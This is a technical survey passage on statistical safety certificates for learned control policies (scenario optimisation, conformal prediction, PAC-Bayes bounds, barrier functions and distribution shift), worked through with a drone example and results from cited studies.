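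Kong and colleagues first train the whole network, then freeze every layer except the last. The output of B is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the conditions at each sampled state are linear in the last layer's weights. A linear program finds the weights that maximize H while meeting the conditions at all the sampled states. This is a convex scenario program, so the 2008 theorem applies. For an inverted pendulum, the last layer has 16 weights and a constant term, which together with H make 18 variables. With 100,000 sampled states and δ = 10⁻⁹, the binomial formula gives ε = 0.056%, as they report. With a million states, ε falls to 0.0056%.

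The fitted certificate gave the pendulum a 99.7% probability of reaching its goal safely, and the computation took 2.7 seconds. The last step was needed because, in every test, the network broke a condition at one or more sampled states before the linear program adjusted it. The method also scaled much better than dividing the state space into cells. For a system with five state variables, it took 2.8 seconds, while their cell-based method needed 342,208 cells and almost 32 hours. However, the cell-based method proved its conditions at every state.

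The 99.7% holds only if the conditions are also met in the small region where the scenario theorem allows them to fail, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge. This caveat matters most in high dimensions. In their test with ten state variables, each variable ranges over 200 units, so a box 40 units wide in every direction takes up only about one ten-millionth of the volume, yet it can stretch from the starts to the goal. Even with a million sampled states, the certificate allows the conditions to fail on a set more than a thousand times as large as the box. The sampling puts extra weight on the starts and the goal, but a million draws would probably include no state from the part of the box between them. The theorem does not rule out a failure confined to that part, although a smooth network is unlikely to fail only there.

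### From 99.9% of states to a whole flight

Suppose the barrier conditions hold at 99.9% of the drone's positions within 1 metre of the centre line, and a flight takes 100 steps. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). This suggests that the drone meets a violating state on at most 100 × 0.1% = 10% of flights. The union bound doesn't require the steps to be independent. If they were, the figure would be 9.5%.

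The calculation requires each step to have at most a 0.1% chance of reaching a violating state. The scenario theorem guarantees this only for states drawn from the sampling distribution. The first state of a flight may come from that distribution, but later states depend on the policy and may be distributed differently.

For example, suppose the policy follows the rule x → 0.8x everywhere except within a millimetre of the centre line, where the network has learned an output that sends the drone into a wall. The condition fails at only 0.1% of positions. But the policy steers towards the centre line, and since 0.8³¹ is just under 0.001, the drone enters the bad strip within 31 steps from any start, so every flight of 100 steps crashes. Policies that steer accurately are especially prone to this problem, because their flights concentrate on a small set of states.

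A limit on how quickly the policy concentrates states would help, but only for short flights. Outside the bad strip, the drone's policy multiplies distances by 0.8 at each step, which makes the states 1.25 times as dense. If the first state comes from the sampling distribution, the bound on the chance of a violation therefore grows by a factor of 1.25 at each step. The sum of these bounds is 3.3% for ten steps and exceeds 100% at 25 steps.

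In *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024) find this mistake in an earlier method, which chained single steps from uniformly sampled states. They build an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states, from sampled trajectories of a fixed length, and their guarantee covers behaviour over that length. To extend it further, they need some knowledge of the dynamics, such as a limit on how much the system's response can differ between neighbouring states.

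The 10% figure is valid if each sampled state comes from a random step of a separate flight flown by the policy. The 0.1% then bounds the average violation probability over the 100 steps, and multiplying it by 100 bounds the sum in the union bound. Bounding the average at 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 flights with no violation at the sampled step. Checking only one step per flight is wasteful, because if the engineer checks every step of those flights and still finds no violation, the same formula bounds the risk for a whole flight at 0.1%.

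Even a valid 10% bound may greatly overstate the danger, because a rise in B at one state does not necessarily lead to a crash. The share of violating states can be much higher or much lower than the share of unsafe flights.

### Sampling the noise and checking every state

When only the noise is unknown, an engineer can sample it and impose the barrier conditions at every state. The bound must then hold at all states at once. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) distinguishes this from a weaker bound, which holds with a given confidence at any one state fixed in advance. The weaker bound may be true at one state and false at another for the same noise sample, so an engineer cannot simply apply it to each state that a flight happens to visit.

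Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design*, obtain a bound for all states. They assume that the engineer knows the dynamics exactly, apart from the noise, and that the dynamics are linear in each of several regions. Their barrier function B lies between 0 and M. It is at most γ at the starting states and at least 1 at the unsafe states, and it rises by at most c per step on average. The system then stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − (γ + cT).

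Each scenario is one draw of the noise. For every sampled draw, the program requires B to rise by at most c − ν at every safe state, where ν is a safety margin. Because B is piecewise linear, a standard result in optimisation reduces this requirement at infinitely many states to finitely many linear constraints. The margin accounts for noise that the sample missed. At any state, the requirement fails with probability at most ε, and B never exceeds M, so a margin of εM/(1 − ε) is enough to keep the average rise below c.

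With M = 1 and ε = 0.1%, the margin is about 0.1%. If B stays level under the sampled noise, c must be at least as large as the margin, so cT is about 10% over 100 steps. The union bound gives the same figure, but here the calculation is valid because the limit on B's rise applies at whatever state the system reaches.

For a simple drone model, Mathiesen and colleagues certified a 99.5% probability of staying below a speed limit for ten steps, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. For a vehicle in gusty wind, increasing the number of pieces in the barrier from 18 to 126 raised the certified probability from 61.8% to 99.4%. An older method, which replaces the average over the noise with a sample average, certified 95% for the drone and nothing for the vehicle, at a lower confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. But on the simplest test system, the older method certified 91%, compared with 77% for the new one.

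The size of the linear program grows with the square of the number of pieces. This makes the method hard to apply to a large neural-network policy, which may divide the state space into a huge number of regions with different rules.

### Sampling whole flights

An engineer who can run the policy from start to finish can treat each flight as one scenario, which then includes whatever states the policy steers into. The main limitation is that the guarantee covers only flights no longer than the sampled ones, whereas a valid barrier can cover flights of any length.

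Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, bounded the risk for policies trained by reinforcement learning to steer past an obstacle, drive a car up a hill or balance a pole on a cart. For each task, they drew 10,000 trajectories and added up a cost for every step in an unsafe region. They removed the trajectories whose total cost exceeded a threshold and fitted a linear barrier function to the rest. They then calculated the bound from the number removed, using Campi and Garatti's theorem on dropped scenarios.

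With 99.999% confidence, well-trained policies stayed within the threshold with probabilities of at least 99.7%, 82.4% and 98.4% in the three tasks. For policies with less training, the certified probabilities were 33.3%, 30.3% and 14.1%. These figures are not probabilities of avoiding the unsafe region, because a trajectory could enter it and still stay within the threshold. In the first two tasks, the threshold was 20 and each unsafe step added 10 to the total, so two unsafe steps were allowed. The pole task allowed four.

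The fitted barriers did not separate safe from unsafe states either. For the well-trained policies, the barriers still enclosed between 783 and 9,433 sampled unsafe states. The certified probabilities depend only on the number of trajectories over the threshold, so Singh and Easwaran would have got the same figures without fitting a barrier. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) develops a similar approach that fits the barrier in a compressed representation of the state and expands the enclosed region outwards from initial states assumed to be safe.

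### One outlier in a reachable tube

Reachability analysis computes the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which a system will hit an obstacle even with the best possible control. A safe start must lie outside this set. The usual method assigns each state a value equal to the smallest clearance along the best trajectory from that state. Computing these values on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables, so a tool called DeepReach trains a neural network to approximate them and derives a policy from the approximation.

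*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) tests such networks on three cars that must avoid one another, a problem with nine state variables. The network sometimes assigns a positive value to a state from which its policy causes a collision. To correct for this, Lin and Bansal's first verification method found the highest value at any sampled state where the policy failed and accepted only states with higher values. A single badly misjudged state could therefore disqualify a large part of the state space.

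Their later method allows for such outliers. The engineer chooses a candidate region, draws N starts from it, runs the policy from each start and counts the failures, k. The bound ε is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures in N runs would have probability δ. With no failures, this is the formula for clean runs. In one example with 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs, the method certified with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of starts in the region were safe. Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction gives the same bound.

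With δ = 10⁻¹⁶, tolerating some failures enlarged the certified region for the three cars by about 45%. It also lowered the certified share of safe starts from 99.999% to 99.974%, which raises the permitted number of failures from 1 to 26 per 100,000 starts. Comparing a thousand candidate regions would lower the confidence only from 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ to 1 − 10⁻¹³.

Lin and Bansal also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, penalising overoptimistic errors a thousand times as heavily as overcautious ones. At a required safety level of 99.99%, retraining enlarged the certified region by 2.3% for the cars and 9.6% for a rocket landing. For a rocket that also had to avoid no-go zones, the original network produced no region that met the requirement, but the retrained network produced a sizeable one.

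These guarantees cover complete runs, so they avoid the problem of chaining single steps, but they still depend on how the engineer samples the starting states. If 0.01% of a region is unsafe and real runs often begin in the unsafe part, the actual failure rate will be much higher than 0.01%.

### Learning a barrier from trajectories

*Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) uses whole trajectories to fit the barrier itself. For a flight of T steps, it lets B rise at each step by less than 1/T of the gap between B's highest value at the starting states and its lowest value at the unsafe states. In the corridor example this gap is 0.5, so over 100 steps B may rise by just under 0.005 per step without reaching an unsafe value.

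Their training algorithm, which is related to Pick-to-Learn, adjusts a neural barrier B by gradient descent and keeps a list of influential trajectories. The algorithm adds a trajectory to the list if B handles it at least as badly as those already listed and correcting the error would push the weights in a conflicting direction. If the final barrier still fails on some trajectories, the algorithm discards the listed ones and restarts with the rest. The number of listed or discarded trajectories determines the bound on the probability that B breaks its condition somewhere along a new trajectory. This also bounds the probability of an unsafe trajectory, as long as B meets the other conditions, which the algorithm checks on a dense set of fixed points.

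Rickard and colleagues compare this with checking whether each trajectory enters the unsafe region. The table gives averages over five repetitions, each with 1,000 trajectories and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| System | Risk bound with a learned barrier | Risk bound from a direct check | Computing time, barrier and direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, always safe | 5.2% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours and 7 seconds |
| Eight variables, always safe | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.3 and 2.3 seconds |
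| Two variables, sometimes unsafe | 38.8% | 4.2% | 5 hours and 3 seconds |

In the last system, about 1.1% of new trajectories were unsafe, so the barrier's bound was very loose. The eight-variable result shows that the difficulty of separating safe from unsafe trajectories matters more than the number of variables. The direct check is the better choice for an engineer who only wants to know the risk. Rickard and colleagues argue that a barrier is still useful in its own right and could help engineers design controllers.

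Rickard and colleagues also compare their method with one by Nejati and colleagues, which samples single states but can prove that every trajectory is safe. Nejati's method requires a known limit on how fast the dynamics and the barrier can change between neighbouring states, so that if the conditions hold with enough margin at a dense enough sample, they must hold everywhere in between. For a motor with two state variables, this took 257,149 samples at 99% confidence. Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories to make a weaker claim with the same confidence, that the risk is at most 1%. But the number of samples Nejati's method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables, and in a test with four variables its guaranteed confidence was 10⁻³⁰, which is useless.

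### Bounding the average number of violations

A predictive controller replans at every step, so it can use new noise scenarios for the current state. *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions* (do Nascimento, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2024) combines this resampling with a barrier condition. At each step, the controller searches for inputs that satisfy the condition under m sampled disturbances.

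For a linear system with convex constraints, the average risk at each step is at most ρ/(m + 1), where ρ is an upper bound on the number of support constraints. This is the bound d/(N + 1) from the convex theory, applied separately at each state. It holds whatever state the controller has reached, provided the program always has a solution. Because expectations add even when the steps depend on one another, the expected share of steps with a violation is also at most ρ/(m + 1).

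In an example from do Nascimento and colleagues, four drones swap positions without colliding. There are six pairs of drones and ρ is 6, so bounding the average share of violations at 5% takes 119 scenarios per step. In 100 simulated runs of 90 steps, with 59 scenarios per step, the average share of violations stayed below the theoretical limit of 10%.

This kind of average suits a limit that the system can exceed briefly without harm, such as a comfortable room temperature. It is less suitable for collisions, because a 5% average over 90 steps allows an average of 4.5 violations per flight, so every flight could include at least one. The union bound is valid here, because the bound on the probability of violation at each step applies to the state actually reached. But using it to keep the probability of any violation in 90 steps to at most 5% would take 10,799 scenarios at every step instead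 of 119.

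## When is a held-out test or another method better?

Pick-to-Learn and the convex theorems let an engineer use the same data to choose a policy and to bound its risk. A simpler alternative is to train on part of the data and test the finished policy on the rest, which often gives a smaller upper bound on the risk. Engineers who certify learned controllers also use conformal prediction, which rests on the same mathematics as the scenario approach, and PAC-Bayes bounds, which rest on different mathematics.

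### Counting failures

Suppose the drone's policy is final, and the engineer then flies it in n fresh winds and sees r failures. The upper bound on its risk is the value of ε that solves

Σ_{i=0}^{r} C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{n−i} = δ.

The left-hand side is the probability that a policy with risk ε would fail r times or fewer. With r = 0, it reduces to the formula for clean runs. With 300 runs and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 4.5% after no failures, 5.4% after one and 6.9% after three. The engineer doesn't have to know r in advance. Whatever the true risk is, the bound falls below it only if the number of failures is unusually low, and the probability of a number that low is at most δ.

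*Sample Compression Unleashed*, which builds on this formula, describes it as the tightest possible test-set bound for pass-or-fail outcomes, assuming only that the data are i.i.d. The formula doesn't include the number of weights in the policy or any details of its training.

A held-out test requires splitting the winds between training and testing. Training on fewer winds usually gives a worse policy, and testing on fewer gives a looser bound. Retraining on all the data after the test doesn't help, because the bound applies only to the policy that was tested.

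### Ranking scores

A held-out test needs a pass mark, such as the clearance the drone must keep, whereas split conformal prediction finds a limit from the data. The engineer trains the policy, runs it in n further winds, called the calibration set, and gives each flight a score, such as f, where higher is worse. If there are no ties, the score of a new flight is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The new score therefore has a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 1) of exceeding the calibration score that has r others above it. With 300 calibration flights, the probability that a new flight scores worse than the third-worst of them is 3/301, or about 1%.

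This 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. To bound the risk for the actual set with confidence 1 − δ, the engineer solves the same equation as for a held-out test, with r now the number of calibration scores above the limit. With the limit set at the third-worst flight's score and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 6.2%. In conformal prediction the engineer chooses this count and reads the limit off the scores, instead of setting the limit and counting the flights beyond it as in a held-out test. The engineer has to choose the rank before looking at the scores, or divide δ among all the ranks to be compared.

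*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) shows how useful this choice of limits can be. In its example, a controller forecasts a system's output four steps ahead and needs a safety margin around each forecast. Calafiore computed the margins from 120 calibration runs, allowed a total risk of 22% over the four steps, and split that risk between the steps in several ways. For every split, the output left the margins in only about 6% of new runs.

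Both versions had the same total risk bound and 92.6% confidence, but the way they divided the risk among the steps still affected control. Allocating more of the risk to the later steps narrowed the margins there, so the controller could apply an average input of 0.35, and the system exceeded its output limit in 1.7% of runs. Allocating more to the earlier steps reduced the average input to 0.24 and the violation rate to 0.25%.

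### A scenario program with one variable

Certifying a fixed policy is itself a small scenario program. θ no longer changes, so the only variable is a limit γ on the score:

minimise γ subject to f(θ, w_i) ≤ γ for i = 1, …, N.

The solution is the worst observed score, and the only support constraint is the wind that produced it. A violation is a new flight with a score above γ. Because the program always has exactly one support constraint, the 2008 theorem holds with equality for d = 1, and the probability that the risk exceeds ε is (1 − ε)^N.

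Dropping the r worst winds lowers γ to the highest remaining score. With one variable, the leading factor in the theorem on dropped scenarios equals 1, leaving the binomial sum for a held-out test with r failures. Calafiore shows that the risk follows a Beta distribution whose mean, (r + 1)/(N + 1), is the conformal guarantee. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) also writes conformal prediction as a scenario program whose only variable is the score limit.

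O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, use this program to derive both conformal guarantees, the average one and the one with its own confidence level. They also derive a scenario guarantee from conformal prediction, starting with a convex program in d variables that always has d support constraints. They add one new wind to the N in the sample, solve the program again with all N + 1, and use each wind's constraint value at the new solution as its score.

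As in the earlier proof about the average risk, the original policy fails in the new wind exactly when that wind is a support constraint of the larger program. The d support constraints are at their limit, so they all have the highest score, zero. The policy therefore fails exactly when the new wind ranks among the d worst of N + 1, and the conformal guarantee limits the probability of this to d/(N + 1). Ties can only make this bound more conservative.

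The result is the bound on the average risk that Calafiore and Campi proved in 2005. O'Sullivan and colleagues do not recover the full distribution of the risk this way, and they leave programs with fewer than d support constraints for later work. Calafiore extends the argument to programs that drop r scenarios, for which the average risk is at most (r + d)/(N + 1). The rule for dropping scenarios must be stable, meaning that the decision does not change if we delete a scenario that was neither dropped nor needed to determine it. Calafiore presents this as a new interpretation of known bounds rather than an improvement on them.

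O'Sullivan and colleagues compare their exact formula with an approximation from the conformal literature that raises the rank by a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 300 calibration flights and δ = 10⁻⁶, the lowest risk bound that the approximation can certify is about 15.5%, compared with 4.5% for the exact formula.

They also criticise Lin and Bansal's study of reachable tubes for applying the theorem on dropped scenarios to a number of failures, r, counted after the fact, when the theorem requires r to be fixed in advance. The objection to the proof is correct, but it doesn't change the bound for a region chosen beforehand, because the held-out formula allows any r and gives the same value.

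### Paying for distance from a prior

PAC-Bayes bounds, like Pick-to-Learn, use all the data for both training and certification. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a prior, Q₀, which is a probability distribution over policies. After seeing the data, the engineer chooses another distribution, Q, that favours policies that did well. In McAllester's version, which Paccagnan and colleagues use to introduce the method, the following holds with confidence 1 − δ for every Q at once:

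average risk under Q ≤ average failure rate under Q on the data + √((KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if Q equals the prior, and it grows as Q concentrates on policies that are unlikely under the prior. Because the bound holds for every Q, the engineer can search for the Q with the lowest bound.

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 10,000 settings of the drone's gains, and Q puts all its weight on one of them. KL is then ln 10,000, or about 9.2. If that setting has no failures in 1,000 winds, McAllester's bound for δ = 10⁻⁶ is 11.7%. His formula is loose when failures are rare, and a refinement called the PAC-Bayes-kl bound gives 2.7%. Multiplying the clean-run probability by the number of candidates gives 2.3%, so PAC-Bayes has no advantage here. It becomes useful when the parameters are continuous and the candidates can't be counted.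 But KL can be large for a neural network, and at a KL of 1,000 even the refined bound is 64%.

Majumdar and colleagues introduced this approach for robots in 2018, and applied it to neural-network policies for grasping and to a small real drone flying among obstacles. Their bounds cover a policy drawn at random from Q. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, use a version that suits control engineers better, because it certifies one controller, drawn once from Q and then kept. For a controller θ and a cost between 0 and C, the average cost in new disturbances is at most

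average cost on the data + (1/λ)·(ln(Q(θ)/Q₀(θ)) + ln(1/δ)) + λC²/(8N),

where λ is a positive number fixed in advance. The ratio Q(θ)/Q₀(θ) measures how much more probable the data made this particular controller.

The prior can also reflect engineering knowledge. Boroujeni and colleagues' prior contains only neural-network controllers that keep the system stable, whatever their weights. They assume a known model, which lets them replay recorded disturbances under any controller. This replay is impossible without a model, so *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2026) uses a finite list of controllers and separate recorded trajectories for each one.

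In reinforcement learning, the states within an episode depend on one another, so an engineer cannot count them as separate data points. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, allow for this with the mixing time τ, the number of steps after which the system has nearly forgotten where it started. They bound the average return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards with each step counting c times as much as the one before. For T long episodes with rewards between 0 and R, the true average is lower than the estimate by at most

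R·√(τ·(KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(√2/δ))/(T(1 − c²))).

They built a training algorithm around this bound and tested it on four simulated walking and running robots. The robots performed about as well as with soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm that theirs extends, and the certified return moved closer to the measured return as training went on. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning were too loose to be informative at a typical c of 0.99.

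The weak point of Zitouni and colleagues' bound is τ, which they estimate from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades. They acknowledge that underestimating τ makes the guarantee stronger than the data justify. An engineer can avoid τ by treating each episode as one data point, as the scenario approach does. With c = 0.99, McAllester's formula for whole episodes gives about the same margin as theirs when τ is 100 steps, so their bound is an improvement only for systems where the influence of the starting state fades faster than that. Their bound also applies to the average return, so it does not limit how often an episode violates a constraint.

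### A thousand winds, split or whole

Suppose the drone's designer has records of 1,000 winds, cannot get more, and wants a certificate with δ = 10⁻⁶. The designer can train on 700 winds and test on the other 300. If the policy violates no constraints in the test, the bound on the risk is 4.50%. Alternatively, the designer can run Pick-to-Learn on all 1,000. If the final policy needed k = 5 winds, its bound is 2.89%, and if it needed 20, the bound is 5.50%. Pick-to-Learn's bound is lower than the test's up to k = 13, where it is 4.37%, and higher from k = 14, where it is 4.53%.

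This comparison favours the held-out test, because it assumes no failures. A policy with a true risk of 1% gets through 300 winds without a failure only about 5% of the time, and fails three times on average. Each failure raises the held-out bound and gives Pick-to-Learn more room:

| Failures in 300 test winds | Held-out bound | Largest k for which Pick-to-Learn's bound is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 13 |
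| 1 | 5.4% | 19 |
| 3 | 6.9% | 29 |

The crossing point also depends on the confidence and on how the winds are split. With δ = 1%, a clean test gives a bound of 1.5%, and Pick-to-Learn does better only if k is 4 or less. A smaller δ favours Pick-to-Learn because the ln(1/δ) term in its bound is divided by 1,000 winds instead of 300. With δ = 10⁻⁶, testing on 500 winds lowers the held-out bound for a clean test to 2.7%, which Pick-to-Learn again beats only if k is 4 or less, but it leaves only 500 winds for training the policy.

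A smaller bound on the probability of violation doesn't always come with a better policy, as the experiment with handwritten digits showed, so the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a tighter certificate.

### Cheap simulation, scarce data and very large policies

If a trusted simulator can produce new winds with little computation, the held-out test is the best choice for most learned policies. The designer can train on as many winds as necessary, then test the finished policy once on fresh ones. With δ = 10⁻⁶, 13,809 runs without a violation bound the risk at 0.1%. Pick-to-Learn would have to retrain the policy many times for a certificate that is no more useful. Conformal prediction takes just as little computation as the held-out test, and suits a designer who needs a safety margin for another part of the system and has no fixed pass mark.

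Scenario certificates are most useful when each data point is hard to obtain, such as a recorded flight or a patient, and a few data points are enough to determine a good policy. In convex problems, the designer can often get a certificate by solving the program once and counting the support constraints. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) points out that other policies require proof that the training algorithm compresses the data, which Pick-to-Learn provides for deep networks. PAC-Bayes is a reasonable alternative when the designer has a good prior, perhaps from an earlier version of the same machine.

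Every bound that reuses the training data becomes hard to obtain for very large policies. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained the first informative PAC-Bayes bounds for language models with billions of parameters trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Their certified accuracies were within 6–11% of the measured ones. The penalty in their bound depends on the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model, so they had to make this change extremely small.

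They first trained a large update in the usual way. They then trained a second, tiny update, with as few as one adjustable number, to imitate the result, and rounded it to a few levels. The final updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the originals, and the models kept 84–97% of the original performance. With 10,000 training prompts, many sampled answers to each and 95% confidence, their formula gives a penalty of 6.4 percentage points for a 100-bit update. For an update 14,796 times as long, the penalty is over 700 points, so the bound is useless.

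The certificate therefore covers the compressed model, which is somewhat worse than the one the developer would probably prefer to deploy. Zhu and colleagues also show that the compression penalty disappears for prompts that played no part in choosing the model. With 1,000 such prompts, the remaining margin at 95% confidence is 3.9 percentage points for both the full and compressed models.

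## What happens when scenarios are not independent draws from deployment?

A scenario certificate applies to new scenarios from the same distribution as the sample. If the sampled winds depend on one another, or if future winds follow a different distribution, the true risk can be far above the certified bound. The calculation cannot detect either problem because it uses only N, δ and the number of support constraints or failures.

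### Where the proofs use the assumption

The formula for clean runs multiplies N probabilities to get (1 − V)^N, which is correct only if the runs are independent. The proofs of the 2008 theorem and the non-convex bounds also multiply probabilities, to find the chance that a decision based on a few scenarios satisfies the constraints in all the others.

The bound on the average risk, d/(N + 1), requires only that the scenarios are interchangeable. For example, winds that an engineer draws without replacement from a fixed list of records are interchangeable but not independent.

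All the proofs also assume that the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the sample. In the setup of Carè and colleagues, a single distribution P generates the N scenarios, and the risk of any decision is a probability under P. So P must not change between sampling and deployment or depend on which decision the engineer chooses.

Scenarios can be dependent even when each one has the deployment distribution, and the reverse can also happen. If an engineer picks a random moment in a year of wind records and uses the next 299 seconds as scenarios, each second has the right distribution, but the seconds are not independent. If a simulator never generates storms, 299 separate draws from it are independent but have the wrong distribution.

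The bound on V holds even if future flights depend on one another, as long as each is independent of the sample. A flight one minute after the last recorded wind would depend on the sample.

### Consecutive steps are not separate scenarios

Suppose the drone's policy breaks its constraint every second during storms and never in other weather, and that storms occur 10% of the time. An engineer records 299 consecutive seconds in unchanging weather and treats each second as a scenario. There is a 90% chance of no violations, in which case the formula for clean runs gives a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The true risk is 10%, so this procedure produces a false claim 90% of the time instead of at most 5%.

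The remedy is to treat a whole independent episode as one scenario. The 299 seconds then count as a single run without a violation, which bounds the risk at 95%, so the engineer has learned almost nothing. Even whole flights may be too small a unit if several share the same afternoon's weather or the same valley's obstacles.

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, treat each whole trajectory as one scenario. They fit a region for each time step and count a violation if a new trajectory is outside the corresponding region at any step. The states within a trajectory can depend on one another in any way, because P is a distribution over whole trajectories. In one test, they used 1,000 trajectories with 26 states each, which counted as 1,000 scenarios rather than 26,000.

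Deciding what counts as an independent episode is harder when the data come from everyday life. Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*, study a car park that sells storage capacity in the batteries of parked electric cars. Each scenario is a full day of departures and battery capacity. They argue that treating days as i.i.d. is reasonable because departures on a given day correlate very little with those on the same weekday in later weeks.

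Low correlation between days does not guarantee independence, and even independent days may not have the same distribution if more people buy electric cars each year. Treating each whole day as one scenario also leaves few scenarios. The bound for a schedule of K time steps allows up to 2K support constraints, which is 48 for a day of 24 hourly steps. With 52 scenarios from a year of Mondays, the bound on the average risk would be 48/53, or 91%.

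### When the distribution shifts

Let P be the distribution of the sampled winds, P′ the distribution of winds in deployment, and F the set of winds in which the finished policy violates its constraint. The certificate bounds P(F), but the engineer needs to know P′(F).

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between P(A) and P′(A) for any event A. Since F is one such event,

V′ ≤ V + TV,

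where V′ is the risk in deployment. F depends on the policy, and therefore on the data, but this doesn't matter because TV covers every event at once. If the certified risk is 1% and the distance is 0.05, the deployment risk is at most 6%.

A different bound applies if no event becomes more than M times as likely in deployment, so that P′(A) ≤ M·P(A) for every A. Taking A = F gives

V′ ≤ M·V.

Both bounds can be exact. Suppose the policy fails in every storm and never otherwise. Storms make up 1% of the sampled distribution but 6% of deployment, and the mix of other weather is the same in both. The total variation distance is then 0.05 and M is 6, so both formulas give 6%, which is the true risk.

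More scenarios can lower the bound based on M as far as needed if M is finite, but with a distance of 0.05, they can't bring the other bound on the deployment risk below 5%. With M = 5, an engineer can bound the deployment risk at 1% by certifying a risk of 0.2% on the sampled distribution. At 95% confidence, this takes 1,497 runs without a violation, compared with 299 if the scenarios came from the deployment distribution. But M is infinite if deployment includes situations that the sampling could never produce, such as snow.

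Total variation can also exaggerate harmless differences. If a simulator rounds wind speeds to the nearest tenth of a metre per second and real speeds vary continuously, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, even though every real speed is almost the same as a simulated one. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how far scenarios have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

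Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, use this distance to extend scenario certificates to a new distribution. Their motivating example is a device that engineers design in a simulator and use in the real world. They assume that the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most a known number μ. The engineer picks a radius R and counts a scenario as a failure if any point within R of it would break the constraint. The probability of such a failure under P is called the adversarial risk, and

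deployment risk ≤ adversarial risk + μ/R.

The proof pairs each simulated scenario with a real one so that the average distance within pairs is essentially μ. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction μ/R of pairs are more than R apart. In the remaining pairs, if the real scenario violates the constraint, the simulated one is within R of a violating point, so it counts towards the adversarial risk.

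The engineer can bound the adversarial risk from the original data, using a version of complexity that counts the scenarios with a violating point within R and those at the limit of their constraint. In a test on flight data, a prediction band that Campi and colleagues designed to withstand perturbations was 18% wider than an ordinary one, but its bound on the adversarial risk was about a quarter as high.

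Keeping the term μ/R small can require a very large R. Suppose real and simulated winds differ by an average of 0.05 metres per second. Choosing R = 1 metre per second adds 5 percentage points to the bound, and the drone must cope with every wind within 1 metre per second of a sampled one. Reducing the term to 0.1 percentage points would take R = 50 metres per second, which is well above hurricane force. The term disappears only if the engineer knows that no real wind is more than R away from its simulated counterpart.

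Pantazis and Chong tested this bound on a simulated system by slightly shifting the average starting state and noise and increasing their spread by about 5%. The share of 3,000 shifted trajectories that left the fitted regions stayed below the bound for all three region shapes they tried. The shift was small (μ = 0.0243), but keeping the extra term to 10 percentage points would still require an R of 0.243, close to the spread of the starting states. Pantazis and Chong acknowledge that the term can grow large when the distributions differ significantly.

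Another approach is to account for the shift during training. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) requires a policy to meet its constraints under every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training sample. This protects against a shift only if the deployment distribution lies within that distance.

None of these methods can use the original sample to determine the size of the shift, so the engineer has to get it from physical knowledge or deployment data. With enough deployment data, a held-out test of the finished policy may be simpler. A limit on the shift is more useful when the engineer expects to certify many policies for the same setting.

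### From a simulator to hardware

A simulator can be wrong about how often each kind of wind occurs and about how the drone responds to a given wind. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (2024) separates these two errors for a controlled system. Estimating the disturbance distribution from a finite sample leaves an error even if the system model is perfect, and that error vanishes only as the sample grows without limit.

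Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the second kind of error, in the system's response, on real robots. They used wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged robot. They simulated both with the same simple model, in which a robot moves forward and turns. The method has four steps:

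1. Put the real robot in a random state, give it a random command, and record how far its next state is from the model's prediction.
2. Repeat this N times and take the largest error as the gap. This is a scenario program with one variable.
3. Add a random error, up to the size of the gap, to every step of the simulator.
4. Run the controller in randomly generated simulated courses and apply the formula for clean runs.

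For the wheeled robots, 600 measurements gave a gap that covers at least 99.5% of new measurements, with 95% confidence. For the four-legged robot, 100 measurements gave 97% coverage. To make the measurements nearly independent, Akella and colleagues kept each random command running for a while before sending the robot to its next random position. They then ran each controller on 300 simulated courses to certify that it would succeed on at least 99% of new ones, with 95% confidence.

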